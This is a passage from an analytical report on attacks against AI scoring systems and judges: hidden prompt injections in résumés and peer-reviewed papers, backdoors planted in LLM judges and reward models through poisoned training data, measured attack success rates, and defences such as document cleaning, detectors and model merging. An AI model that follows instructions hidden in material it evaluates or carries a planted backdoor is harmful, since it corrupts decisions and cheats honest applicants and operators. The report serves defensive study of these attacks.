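| T2, prompt injection | An applicant hides instructions to the model in the proposal | No, a crafted submission |
| T3, output tampering | An insider or altered software changes the score before the agency records it | Yes |
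| T4, wrong model or rubric | The agency runs a version it did not declare, by mistake or because someone swapped it | Yes |
| T5, input silencing | The model receives a proposal with the unfavourable parts removed | Yes |
| T6, infrastructure breach | The hosting company reads the weights, the rubric or the model's working | No, but it makes T1 easier |

The list is useful because it includes honest mistakes under T4 and tampering on both sides of the model under T3 and T5. It also shows that secrecy conflicts with checking, because the agency hides the model and rubric to prevent T1, but applicants then can't tell whether T3, T4 or T5 has happened to them. Bicakci proposes signed evidence from the hardware, which lets the auditor check the procedure while the model stays secret. Secrecy has limits even without leaks, because applicants can still study which proposals won.

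Every threat on the list with a stated direction favours the applicant. T5, for instance, covers only the removal of content that would have lowered the score. But grants come out of a limited budget, so an insider could also help one applicant by deleting the strongest pages from everyone else's proposals. Bicakci's proposed technical check, which ties the text the model received to the original file, could detect either kind of deletion. An agency that copied only T5's definition might forget to test for deletions that lower a score.

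More seriously, the list omits dishonest data suppliers and providers whose model was already corrupt when the agency approved it. T4 covers only departures from the declared model, so it would miss a backdoor in the declared model itself. Bicakci acknowledges that the hardware evidence can't establish whether the approved model is any good. The list also treats the evaluation as a single step, while a real agency might use separate models to check eligibility, technical merit and fit with its strategy. Bicakci leaves chains of models to future work.

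### What the research and the standard frameworks cover

Research on language-model judges concentrates on a few of these attacks. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works and selected 45, published between 2020 and 2026. They sorted the 45 by whether the judge was a target of attack, a tool for attacking something else, a defence, an object of evaluation, or a method of evaluating other systems. Only eight are about attacks on the judge, and a ninth uses a judge to attack another system. These numbers reflect what researchers have studied and are weak evidence of what attackers do. The selection also favoured established researchers, since a preprint could qualify only if one of its authors had more than 5,000 citations.

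Al Masoud and colleagues divide the eight attacks into two that happen during training and six that happen when the judge is in use. One of the training attacks is a backdoor, studied at three levels of attacker access, from planting text online to supplying the finished weights. The other changes the rubric. Its place in that group is debatable because the attacker edits only the written instructions, not the weights or the training data. A check that the model file is intact would therefore miss this attack.

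The survey also distinguishes an attacker who writes the text being judged from one who can change the judge's instructions. This report calls the first a crafted submission and the second compromise. In one of the eight studies, attacks through the instructions succeeded 15 percentage points more often on average. None of the eight changes the score after the judge has produced it. The survey describes the software that extracts and averages scores, but lists no attacks on it.

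NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current edition of the institute's taxonomy, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models, the goals are to disrupt service, produce wrong results or extract private information. The capabilities include control over training data, live cases, the model or its source code, and the ability to query the model. These categories describe the labelling worker and the thief well, but they don't fit an engineer who rewrites the score before it reaches the decision rule, because NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

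That division of labour would be sensible if traditional assessments covered the rest, but Smith and Ingram argue that these assessments often don't, because they overlook attackers who aim to manipulate an AI system's output. A conventional assessment of the bank might rate the interpreting code as low-risk because it holds no customer data and isn't connected to the internet. An assessment of the model wouldn't include that code. Yet in the DICE tests, an altered interpreting component produced the wrong decision every time.

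ATLAS covers the infrastructure as well as the model. MITRE organises it into 16 tactics, which run from gathering information through password theft to the final effect on the victim. It has grown quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project helped to develop more than 45 techniques and more than 20 case studies, and that updates now come monthly. The description of the last tactic, Impact, comes close to the problem here: "business processes can look fine, but may have been altered". But the tactics follow the attacker's progress rather than the path of a case, and none of them corresponds to extraction, question writing or interpretation. The bank therefore has to work out which techniques apply at each of its own stages.

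The OWASP AI Exchange separates threats that arrive as input from those that arise during development or in the running system. Its input chapter is the most practical of these sources on record-keeping. It recommends logging the input, the preprocessing steps, the model and prompt versions, the output and any later processing. It also warns that a signature on the response alone proves little, because the same input can produce different outputs, and recommends a signed receipt linking the input, settings and output. Such a receipt might have exposed the stale answers in the DICE study, provided it identified the version of the record. But the chapter covers only threats that begin with a crafted input, so it doesn't explain which changes to the later stages these logs should catch. A bank that used it alone would collect good evidence without considering the engineer as a possible attacker.

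### The duty under Article 15

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The list does not include changing a score after the model has returned it, but the general reference to outputs appears to cover that. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder better than an employee with a valid account.

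The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including the credit scoring of individuals, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A bank's loan model will therefore have to meet Article 15 from December 2027, but its payment screening will not, at least under that entry.

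Even a willing bank may find it hard to meet the requirement. *Outsourced Intelligence* points out that technical standards are developing more slowly than the law. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, supports risk management but doesn't specify how to find or remove a backdoor in a large model.

### The public record

*Outsourced Intelligence* found no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in a production decision model, such as a vendor's credit model that secretly approved fraudulent loans. The ratings in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue were consistent with this as of May 2026. MITRE rates the maturity of each technique on a scale introduced in its *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" that attackers have used it in a real incident. MITRE's *Poison AI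 Model* covers attackers who change a model's weights or interfere with its training, whether to affect chosen cases or to make the model worse in general. In May, PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces the catalogue, listed that technique as "demonstrated".

This is weak confirmation because MITRE's ratings depend on largely the same public reports as the article. Neither source covers the second half of 2026, so the finding has support up to May, and a later case could have overturned it.

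Attackers have corrupted training data in practice. PromptRiskDB lists training data poisoning as realized, and nccdavid cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to produce offensive replies. Tay wasn't a scorer, and its failure was obvious to anyone who read its replies, so it is a poor guide to a covert attack on a fraud model.

Attackers have also used the supply chain for AI software. Smith and Ingram describe a malicious package from late 2022 that took the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and collected usernames, files and other data from the machines that installed it. In early 2024, security researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and others were still turning up a year later. These models exploited a storage format that can run code when somebody loads the file. Both cases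 show that attackers can get harmful files into places that model builders trust. But the attackers were after the computers and the data on them, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they changed a score.

The confirmed frauds against decision systems, such as the Shanghai tax case and the false unemployment claims in California, used false evidence and did not tamper with the scorer. This may be because false evidence is easier. A thief who can pass an identity check with a wig and a forged licence has little reason to corrupt a model. Fraud cost banks $13.7 billion in 2024 by MITRE's figure, so thieves are clearly getting past the checks.

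The lack of reports might also mean that operators don't detect the attacks. For a backdoor to become public, the operator has to notice the bad decisions, establish that someone caused them deliberately, and disclose it. *Outsourced Intelligence* illustrates the second step with a system whose approval rate falls from 87% to 79% in a quarter. An attack could cause that drop, but so could a change in the economy or in the applicants.

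A rough calculation shows how much underreporting matters. Let *p* be the share of backdoored production scorers that become public and *N* the number that exist. If each becomes public independently, the chance of seeing no reports is about e^(−pN), which falls below 5% once *N* exceeds 3/*p*. If every case became public, an empty record would make more than three cases unlikely. But suppose operators notice one case in five, trace one in five of those to an attacker, and publish one in four of those they trace. Then *p* is 1%, and an empty record is compatible with up to 300 cases. These fractions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

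The value of *p* also depends on the attack. Ruining all of a bank's scores would cause a visible failure that customers, journalists and regulators would want explained. The lack of recorded cases is therefore fairly good evidence that crude sabotage of production scorers is rare, but it is much weaker evidence against subtler attacks, such as stealing five payments a day.

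## Submissions written to change their own score

An attacker can write a submission that changes its own score because the scorer has to read what the person being scored supplies. For example, a thief chooses the details of a fraudulent payment, and a job applicant writes the résumé. Unlike planting a backdoor, this attack requires no access to the model's training.

### Features the subject controls

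The bank's three-feature fraud model gives a payment with all three warning signs a z of 2.9 and a score of 0.95. A thief can lower z by at most the sum of the weights on the features they control. A thief who controls only the amount can remove 2.4, which lowers the score to 0.62, and the bank still holds the payment for a reviewer. A thief who can also make the device look familiar can remove another 2.5, which lowers the score to 0.12, and the bank releases the money.

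The bank can do this calculation before it deploys a model. It should also consider what the thief gives up by making each change, since keeping to ordinary amounts means stealing less. The worst features to rely on are those a subject can change without giving up anything they wanted.

In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber showed that Cylance, an antivirus product that scored files with a neural network, relied too heavily on file details that a malware author could supply. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% of the malicious files tested, while Cylance's own tests gave 50%. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes a rate close to 90% on a sample of 384. Cylance released a fix within three days. It removed the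 features most open to tampering, made the software that reads files check for manipulation, and changed the model to detect when a few features dominated a score. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the reported attack but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

In the Proofpoint case, also from 2019, the company's email filter wrote its spam scores into message headers, where outsiders could collect enough of them to build an imitation of the scorer. According to MITRE, researchers used the imitation to write emails that scored well on the live system. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw as low severity because the exposed score was an interim one that did not block mail by itself, and because most customers also ran a newer engine that updated constantly. The company told customers how to hide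 the scores from outsiders. MITRE classes both cases as exercises, meaning that researchers, not criminals, carried them out.

### Evidence and instructions in one text

A language-model judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in the items it is judging. The formula R = P(X, C), introduced earlier, treats those items and the operator's instructions as separate inputs, but software usually joins them into one sequence of tokens before the model reads them. A sentence in a résumé that is phrased as an instruction then reaches the model in the same form as the employer's real instructions, and the model may follow it. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the inability of language models to tell the two kinds of text apart reliably.

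Malware authors have tried this too. MITRE records a sample from June 2025 that contained text aimed at language models that detect malware. The text did not work on the models that the security company Check Point tested, and the malware looked unfinished.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

The best-documented attempts outside a laboratory come from academic peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 preprints that contained text meant for a language model. Authors often hid such text by making it white or microscopic (*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, 2026). Ten of the 18 preprints asked only for a favourable review. Five asked for acceptance, two of which also asked for a favourable review, and three supplied an outline of the review the authors wanted.

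Some of these authors did not see themselves as cheats. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) describes one who was fairly sure that a language model had written the review that led to their paper's rejection. The editors did nothing about it, so the author began hiding instructions.

The large machine-learning conferences rejected that excuse. One of them, ICML, called the practice misconduct even though its reviewers were not allowed to use language models, and compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one (quoted in Willison, 2025). *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) warned that prompt injection in one paper could lead ICML to reject every paper by any of its authors, including co-authors who knew nothing about it. Another conference, ICLR, treats a hidden instruction as attempted collusion.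 If the instruction produces a favourable machine-written review, ICLR holds the reviewer responsible as well.

ICML then used the same weakness to catch reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, asking for two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who fed the paper to a language model and pasted in the result would probably include both. The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use language models, and rejected 497 papers those reviewers had submitted. Careful offenders could easily avoid the trap, so 1% is a minimum.

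In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models followed the hidden text more than 80% of the time. That text asked for a stock phrase, though, which is a more innocent request than asking for a high score, and a model might refuse to give a high score more often.

Bans on language models will not solve the problem, because conferences have started to use them officially. The NeurIPS main track is running an experiment with approved models, according to the conference's reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026). A hidden instruction that misled one of these models would affect advice that the conference had authorized.

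### How often judges are misled

The most recent measurements are in Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026). Maloyan attacked five judges on four tasks, including comparing chatbot answers and reviewing code. Each judge faced 50 cases per task, or 200 in all. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least two points or changed which of two answers the judge preferred.

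The strongest attack was an automated search that tried many versions of a text. It succeeded in 73.8% of cases against the small open model Gemma-3-4B, 72.3% against the larger Gemma-3-27B, and 58.2% against Llama-3.2-3B. The rates were 45.7% for GPT-4 and 42.9% for Claude 3 Opus. Each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points, so GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus can't be ranked against each other.

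That search was allowed up to 1,000 queries per attack, and few job applicants could submit a résumé that many times. But an applicant may be able to tune the attack on their own copy of an open model first, since attacks tuned on one open model worked on another in 50.5% to 62.6% of attempts. A plain command with no search succeeded in 29.8% to 66.7% of cases.

Maloyan also tested three filters, which looked for improbable text, instruction-like phrases and prohibited content. Each filter alone reduced the attack success rate to between 58.4% and 67.5%, and all three together reduced it to 42.1%, with a margin of 6.8 points. The baseline seems to have been Gemma-3-4B's 73.8%, so the combined filters made a small open model about as resistant as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were without filters.

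The combined result is close to what independent filters would give. If each let through the same share of attacks as it did alone, the expected rate would be 73.8% × 0.79 × 0.86 × 0.91, or about 46%. At that pace the operator would need about 15 filters to get below 5%, and every filter can also stop honest submissions. (Committees of several different judges did better.)

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are old models, but newer ones have not solved the problem. Liu and colleagues tested long documents, with 100 synthetic examples for each of four tasks. They also recorded how often the attacker's preferred outcome occurred without any attack, which matters because some judges are generous anyway. These are their results for GPT-4.1 under the most effective of six hand-written attacks:

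| Task | What counted as success | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 | 1% | 79% |
| Résumé screening | Candidate shortlisted | 5% | 98% |
| Code review | Change approved | 27% | 86% |
| Email summary | Attacker's link included | 0% | 68% |

The average was 83%. For the much newer GPT-5.6 it was 61%, compared with 8% without an attack. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, it was 98%, compared with 10% without an attack. GPT-5.6 is clearly better, but an employer could hardly rely on a judge that fails this often.

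Synthetic documents might be easier to attack than real ones, but early evidence on real papers was thin. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) notes that it came mostly from manual inspection and small experiments, one of them with 26 papers. In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) took about 500 papers accepted by ICML and hid equivalent instructions in them in four languages, which changed the scores substantially. A filter that recognises commands in only one language is therefore not enough.

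### Cleaning the document and recording what was removed

Normalising a document means converting it to a plain standard form, so that the judge reads only what a human reader would see. Bicakci describes how a grant agency could do this. The software first records a hash (a tamper-resistant checksum) of the original file. It then reads every layer of the document, including comments, metadata and revision history, and keeps only the visible text and the section structure. Finally, it records a hash of the cleaned version and lists anything suspicious in a sanitisation report, which stays with the evaluation.

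Reporting what the software removed from a proposal matters as much as removing it, because an agency that deletes part of a proposal before scoring it is doing what Bicakci's threat model calls input silencing. An auditor who has the original, the cleaned version and a list of the differences can see whether the software removed a hidden command or a paragraph of the applicant's argument.

White text on a white page is hard to detect because the file stores it in the same way as visible text. One remedy is to compare the text stored in the file with the text that optical character recognition (OCR) finds in an image of the page. Any stored text missing from the image must have been invisible. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on hidden prompts in peer review, warns that this method depends on the quality of the OCR and can be expensive at scale.

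Normalising can't stop an attack that isn't disguised. Maloyan examined a competition in which contestants tried to extract secrets from defended language models, and sorted the successful attacks into four classes. Three disguised the form of a request, which normalising defeats. The fourth used ordinary language to persuade the model, which left nothing to normalise. The competition did not involve scoring, but a résumé can also contain persuasive language.

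Cleaning also has drawbacks for honest applicants. Reducing a proposal to text removes its figures. Cleaning may also remove image descriptions written for blind readers, because they are invisible on the page. Bicakci's design also removes zero-width spaces, which can hide a command but are used to mark word boundaries in Khmer.

### Keeping evidence apart from instructions

The most direct remedy would be a judge that never follows instructions in the material it judges. The easiest way to attempt this is to put markers around the submission and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. In tests by Liu and colleagues, attacks on a small Llama model still succeeded 90% to 100% of the time with such markers.

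Training a model to ignore injected instructions works better, at least on short texts. MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of that Llama model trained this way, let through no more than 1% of attacks on three earlier benchmarks, where inputs are at most a few hundred tokens long. It let through 78% on the long documents, though length may not explain the whole gap. Liu and colleagues say they used the same attack throughout, but their long-document figures match their results for a stronger attack. They also caution that the larger version of MetaSecAlign might do better.

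A service that takes the facts and the question in separate fields, as Jev does, keeps them apart on the way to the model, but the model may not treat them differently. Operators can separate them more firmly by passing the scorer a few fixed fields, such as years of experience, instead of free text, because a number leaves little room for an instruction. But some component still has to read the résumé to find that number, and an attacker can try to mislead that component instead. The scorer also loses everything that doesn't fit in a field, which for a research proposal is nearly all of the content.

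### Testing whether the score survives rewording

A score based on a submission's content should stay about the same when the submission is reworded. To test this, the operator can have a separate model rewrite the submission without changing its meaning, then score the new version and compare the two scores. A large drop suggests that the original wording had raised the score.

Maloyan expresses this idea mathematically. Let R be the expected probability that the judge keeps its decision under small changes to the text, and V its vulnerability to attack. Under the thesis's assumptions, V ≤ 1 − R. A judge that keeps its decision 95% of the time would be open to at most 5% of attacks. But the proof covers only attacks that are small changes. Prompt injections usually add whole passages, and Maloyan says the bound does not apply to them.

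The test is still worth running on them, because rewording may break up a carefully tuned passage. But the rewriting model also reads the hidden instruction and might follow it or copy it into the new version, so the document needs cleaning first.

The harder problem is that rewording can also change an honest submission's score. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that one set of meaning-preserving rewrites raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale, and another by 0.45. The first set came from an attack, so neutral rewording would probably change scores less. Even so, an operator who flags every one-point difference will accuse many honest authors, but a three-point threshold would miss attacks that gain two.

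### Whether these defences are fair to honest applicants

Much of the harm from these defences falls on honest people. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 résumés, of which 200 contain hidden instructions. Prompt Guard 2, one of the detectors Liu and colleagues tested, caught every attack on their synthetic résumés but also flagged 41% of the honest ones. At those rates the employer would flag about 4,200 applicants, 95% of them honest. Some groups would be affected more than others, such as researchers who study these attacks. A filter for instruction-like phrases would probably flag *LongPIBench*, which prints examples of attacks, along with much other honest research on the subject.

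If the operator uses the score of the reworded submission for every applicant, those who write well lose an advantage that may be relevant to the job. Those who write in a second language may gain, which many people would consider fairer. A contract or legal argument may be impossible to reword without changing its substance, because the substance depends on the exact words.

Doing nothing is also unfair, because when places are limited, each crafted submission that gets through takes a place from an honest applicant. The objection is therefore strongest against automatic penalties and much weaker against cleaning every submission identically and having a person review suspicious ones. The operator can leave the score unchanged until someone has read the original, and can show the applicant what the software removed.

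This is practical only with a detector that raises few false alarms. PIShield, another detector in the same tests, flagged none of the honest résumés but missed 45% of the attacks. In the employer's pile, it would find about 110 of the 200 crafted résumés. Because the test included only 100 honest résumés, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%, and reviewers might also have to read up to 294 honest applications. That is a reasonable amount of work, but about 90 crafted résumés would get through.

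Human readers can also misjudge a flagged document. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how NeurIPS, like ICML, hid instructions in papers to catch AI peer reviews. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, found the hidden text in one paper, assumed its authors had put it there and rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection only after he saw similar text in a second paper and read other reviewers' discussion of it online. The organisers told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise the authors. Telling everyone about it in advance would have protected those authors better, but would also have alerted the reviewers NeurIPS was trying to catch.

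## Backdoored scoring models and the limits of testing

A crafted submission works only if the scorer already has a weakness. An attacker who can influence training can create one by poisoning, or corrupting, the data the scorer learns from. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a case contains a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. An attacker who controls the finished model can also write a backdoor directly into its weights.

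### How training ties a feature to a score

Suppose the bank's fraud model uses a fourth fact, x₄, which is 1 if a payment has some harmless detail that almost no payment has. An attacker adds fraudulent payments with that detail to the training data and labels them honest. Training can fit these labels most easily by giving x₄ a large negative weight, say −6. A payment with the detail and all three warning signs then has z = 2.9 − 6 = −3.1 and a score of 0.04, so the bank releases it. Payments without the detail have x₄ = 0, so the new weight does not affect their scores.

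The bank normally tests a model on past payments held out of training. If none of those payments has the detail, the backdoored model scores them as a clean model would, so its measured accuracy is the same. An analyst could still find this backdoor by reading the weights, because a weight of −6 on a harmless detail makes no sense. Reading the weights would not work on a language model, which would spread the association over many of them.

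### The BadJudge experiments

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors of this kind in language-model judges. They fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 100,000 graded answers so that it would score answers from 1 to 5. In the main experiments, they poisoned 10% of those examples. They also trained a second model, representing the attacker's product, to include the trigger in everything it wrote. The judge then scored that model's answers to 80 test prompts.

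The researchers compared three levels of access. An attacker with the weakest access publishes text online and hopes a developer collects it. This attacker can put the trigger in good answers but can't set the grades or choose which texts enter the training data. A dishonest annotator can also set the grades. An attacker with full access, such as someone who uploads a finished judge for others to download, controls everything. The table gives the judge's mean score before and after poisoning for three kinds of trigger.

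| Access | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted online | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Dishonest annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Full access | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

When the attacker had full access and used the rare word as the trigger, the backdoored scoring model gave 93.8% of the answers the top score. The answers had not improved, and GPT-4o-mini, which had no part in the attack, gave them an average score of 1.61.

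With the weakest access, the effect was small or absent. The rare word inflated the score by 20%, the figure given in the paper's summary, but the mean was slightly lower with the other two triggers. More access didn't always increase the effect. The style trigger raised the mean by about 2.2 points for both the annotator and the attacker with full control.

Poisoning much less of the data also worked, at least with full access. Tong and colleagues write that poisoning 1% of the data raised the mean score from about 1.4 to 4.6 and won the top score 81.2% of the time. Their detailed results for the same test give a rise from 2.03 to 4.54 and a top score 76.3% of the time. The attack clearly succeeded on either set of numbers, but the claim that it "triples" the score fits only the first. They did not test such small doses at the other levels of access, so their results don't show what the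 bank's dishonest labelling worker, who could change 2% of the labels, would achieve.

The backdoor worked on more than one model. When the attacker had full access and used the rare word as the trigger, judges built on Qwen and Llama 3 gave the top score 90% and 78.8% of the time, respectively. The backdoor also worked when the trigger was outside the answer. The judge gave the top score 60% of the time when the trigger was in the instruction and 67.5% of the time when it was in the scoring rubric. An operator who screens only the submissions could miss a trigger in either place.

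Attackers can also use a backdoor to lower a rival's scores. With full access, the poisoned judge gave the lowest score to 96–100% of a competitor's answers. The clean judge already gave the lowest score to 69–81% of them, which left little room for the attack to lower scores further. The attack also requires the competitor's model to produce the trigger, which Tong and colleagues concede is less practical.

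Judges that choose between two answers were harder to corrupt. With full access and the rare word as the trigger, the attacker won 95% of comparisons, up from 22.5%, but with the other two triggers the attacker won fewer than before.

### Whether ordinary tests would have noticed

The evidence that a backdoored judge behaves normally on clean cases is weaker than the evidence that the attack works. Tong and colleagues measured normal behaviour by how often the judge gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini, and the clean judge did so only 42.5% of the time. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, since GPT-4o-mini can be wrong and a one-point difference counts as disagreement, but agreement this low is a poor baseline for showing that nothing changed. With 80 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the test could miss a substantial loss of quality.

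In the main experiments, agreement after poisoning ranged from 20% to 55%. In some cases it fell far enough that an operator who knew how a clean judge would have performed might have investigated. The same is true of the two-answer judge with the successful backdoor, whose agreement with its reference fell from 78.8% to 53.8%.

Two further tests are better evidence that these attacks can be stealthy. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data of a guardrail, a model that decides whether a prompt is safe. The share of unsafe prompts it passed rose from 45% to 83%, while its accuracy on clean prompts stayed at 92.7%. They also poisoned 20,000 of a reranker's 200,000 training passages. The reranker then put the attacker's document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% for a clean reranker. It scored 0.205 on a standard measure of how highly relevant documents are ranked,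 against 0.226 for the clean one, a drop that an operator would probably accept as ordinary variation.

Detectors that look for the trigger in the submission did badly. One, which flags words that make a sentence improbable, caught 79% to 94% of the triggered answers but also flagged more than 81% of the clean ones, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart. A second, which looks for words that cause abrupt changes inside the model, missed every rare-word and style trigger. In a third test, a larger language model checked for mismatches between the judge's score and its written reasons, and it flagged clean answers more often than triggered ones.

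### Averaging the weights of two models

The most effective defence in BadJudge was to average the weights of two judges. If two models started from the same base, with weights θ_A and θ_B after fine-tuning, the merged model has the weights

θ = ½θ_A + ½θ_B

Developers already merge models in this way to combine skills. Tong and colleagues merged two poisoned judges, one that gives scores and one that picks the better of two answers. In the full-access test with the rare word, merging reduced the share of top scores from 93.8% to 0% and the mean from 4.9 to 1.62, while agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45% to 53.8%. By comparison, further fine-tuning on clean data reduced the share of top scores to 6.25%, and showing the judge worked examples of good evaluation reduced it only to 75%.

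Merging worked much less well when the model had to choose between two answers. The attacker still won 58.8% of comparisons, more than twice the clean rate of 22.5%. When the attacker had the least access, merging raised the attacker's share of wins in the same test from 31.2% to 46.2%.

The usual explanation is that merging dilutes the backdoor. In the bank's model, averaging with a clean copy would halve the planted weight from −6 to −3. The payment with all three warning signs would then score 0.48, which is below the 0.60 threshold for review, so the bank would still release it. Language models are not linear, so averaging may disrupt a backdoor more than this, but whether it works still depends on how strongly the attacker planted the backdoor. Tong and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects the merge. *BadMerging* (2024), which they cite for the explanation, is itself a study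 of backdoor attacks against model merging. An operator should therefore treat the 0% as a result for one attack on one kind of judge.

### Poisoned reward models and rankers

A backdoor in a reward model can spread further than one in a judge, because developers use the reward model's scores to train other models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a small set of poisoned examples teaches the reward model to give false rewards when a certain phrase is present, and how the language model trained with those rewards learns the same association. Replacing the reward model afterwards would not repair the language model.

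*GREAT* (2025) reports that earlier studies steered models in this way by poisoning only 1% to 5% of the preference data. Newer results are more mixed. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test of direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack success rate was 30% for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. One suggested reason is that this method teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, which doesn't always make it produce the preferred answer. However, training without a reward model doesn't always prevent backdoors. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found that a small amount of poisoned data was enough to plant one even when training relied on answers that can be checked.

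Work on rankers often addresses a different problem from backdoored scoring models. *ProGRank* (2026) is designed to lower the ranking of poisoned documents, which attackers craft and submit to a search system whose ranker is intact. In *BadJudge* the ranker itself was corrupt, so a defence that computes its corrected score from the deployed ranker would start from false information.

Researchers have also moved from inspecting submissions to inspecting models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, to detect and reduce such faults. It also shows that somebody who knows the trigger can easily confirm the fault by scoring the same pair of answers with and without it. A negative result rules out only that trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers language models with up to 70 billion weights. One defence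 in its tests sweeps through roughly 24,000 candidate terms and can find only triggers on that list. The researchers used a smaller judge for the sweep because using the study's best one for every candidate would have cost too much.

### Why random tests can't clear a scorer

Suppose a randomly chosen test case contains the trigger with probability *p*. If the tests are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability

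(1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent test has a probability *p* of one in a billion of triggering the backdoor, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take about 3/*p* tests, or three billion.

Running three billion tests is feasible, since it would cost about $80,000 at Jev's price for a short request. But an attacker who plans to write the trigger into the case can make it as rare as they like. If hitting it meant guessing a 128-bit secret, the chance *p* that a test hits it would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and no budget would cover enough tests. If the tests replay real payments, *p* is the share of real payments that contain the trigger, which may be zero. The same applies to known-answer tests in a live system. The tester must also know what the score should have been to recognise a hit.

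Small scorers are an exception because a tester can try every possible input. The bank's original model takes three yes-or-no facts, so it has only eight. Thirty such facts would give about a billion, but a computer could still run a simple model on all of them and list the cases where an added warning sign lowers the score. A judge that reads free text has far too many possible inputs to test this way.

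### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings, no way of choosing test cases does better than chance at finding a backdoor. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on applications it kept back and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter a few minor details of any application so that the classifier approves it, and it sells this service to applicants.

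The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two training procedures. The honest procedure returns a classifier h, while the attacker's returns a classifier h̃ and a key. Anyone with the key can slightly change an input x into an x′ on which h̃ gives the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This includes any test a bank could practically run on a large model.

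The strength of the result depends on what the tester can see.

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | Answers to any inputs the tester chooses | All the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard |

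A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on such functions. In the black-box construction, the classifier contains a check for a digital signature that only the key's owner can produce. Finding even one input on which the backdoored classifier h̃ differs from the original h would require forging a signature. Someone who has seen many altered applications still can't make a new one without the key.

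This construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. The check can also require a lot of computation, as it did in the image-classifier version reported in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025).

The white-box result is stronger because reading the weights doesn't help detect the backdoor. The attacker trains on the agreed data with the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that procedure uses. Telling these numbers from untampered ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The problem is finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid for one kind of network, and finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random graph for the other. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes an implementation for one of the two kinds.

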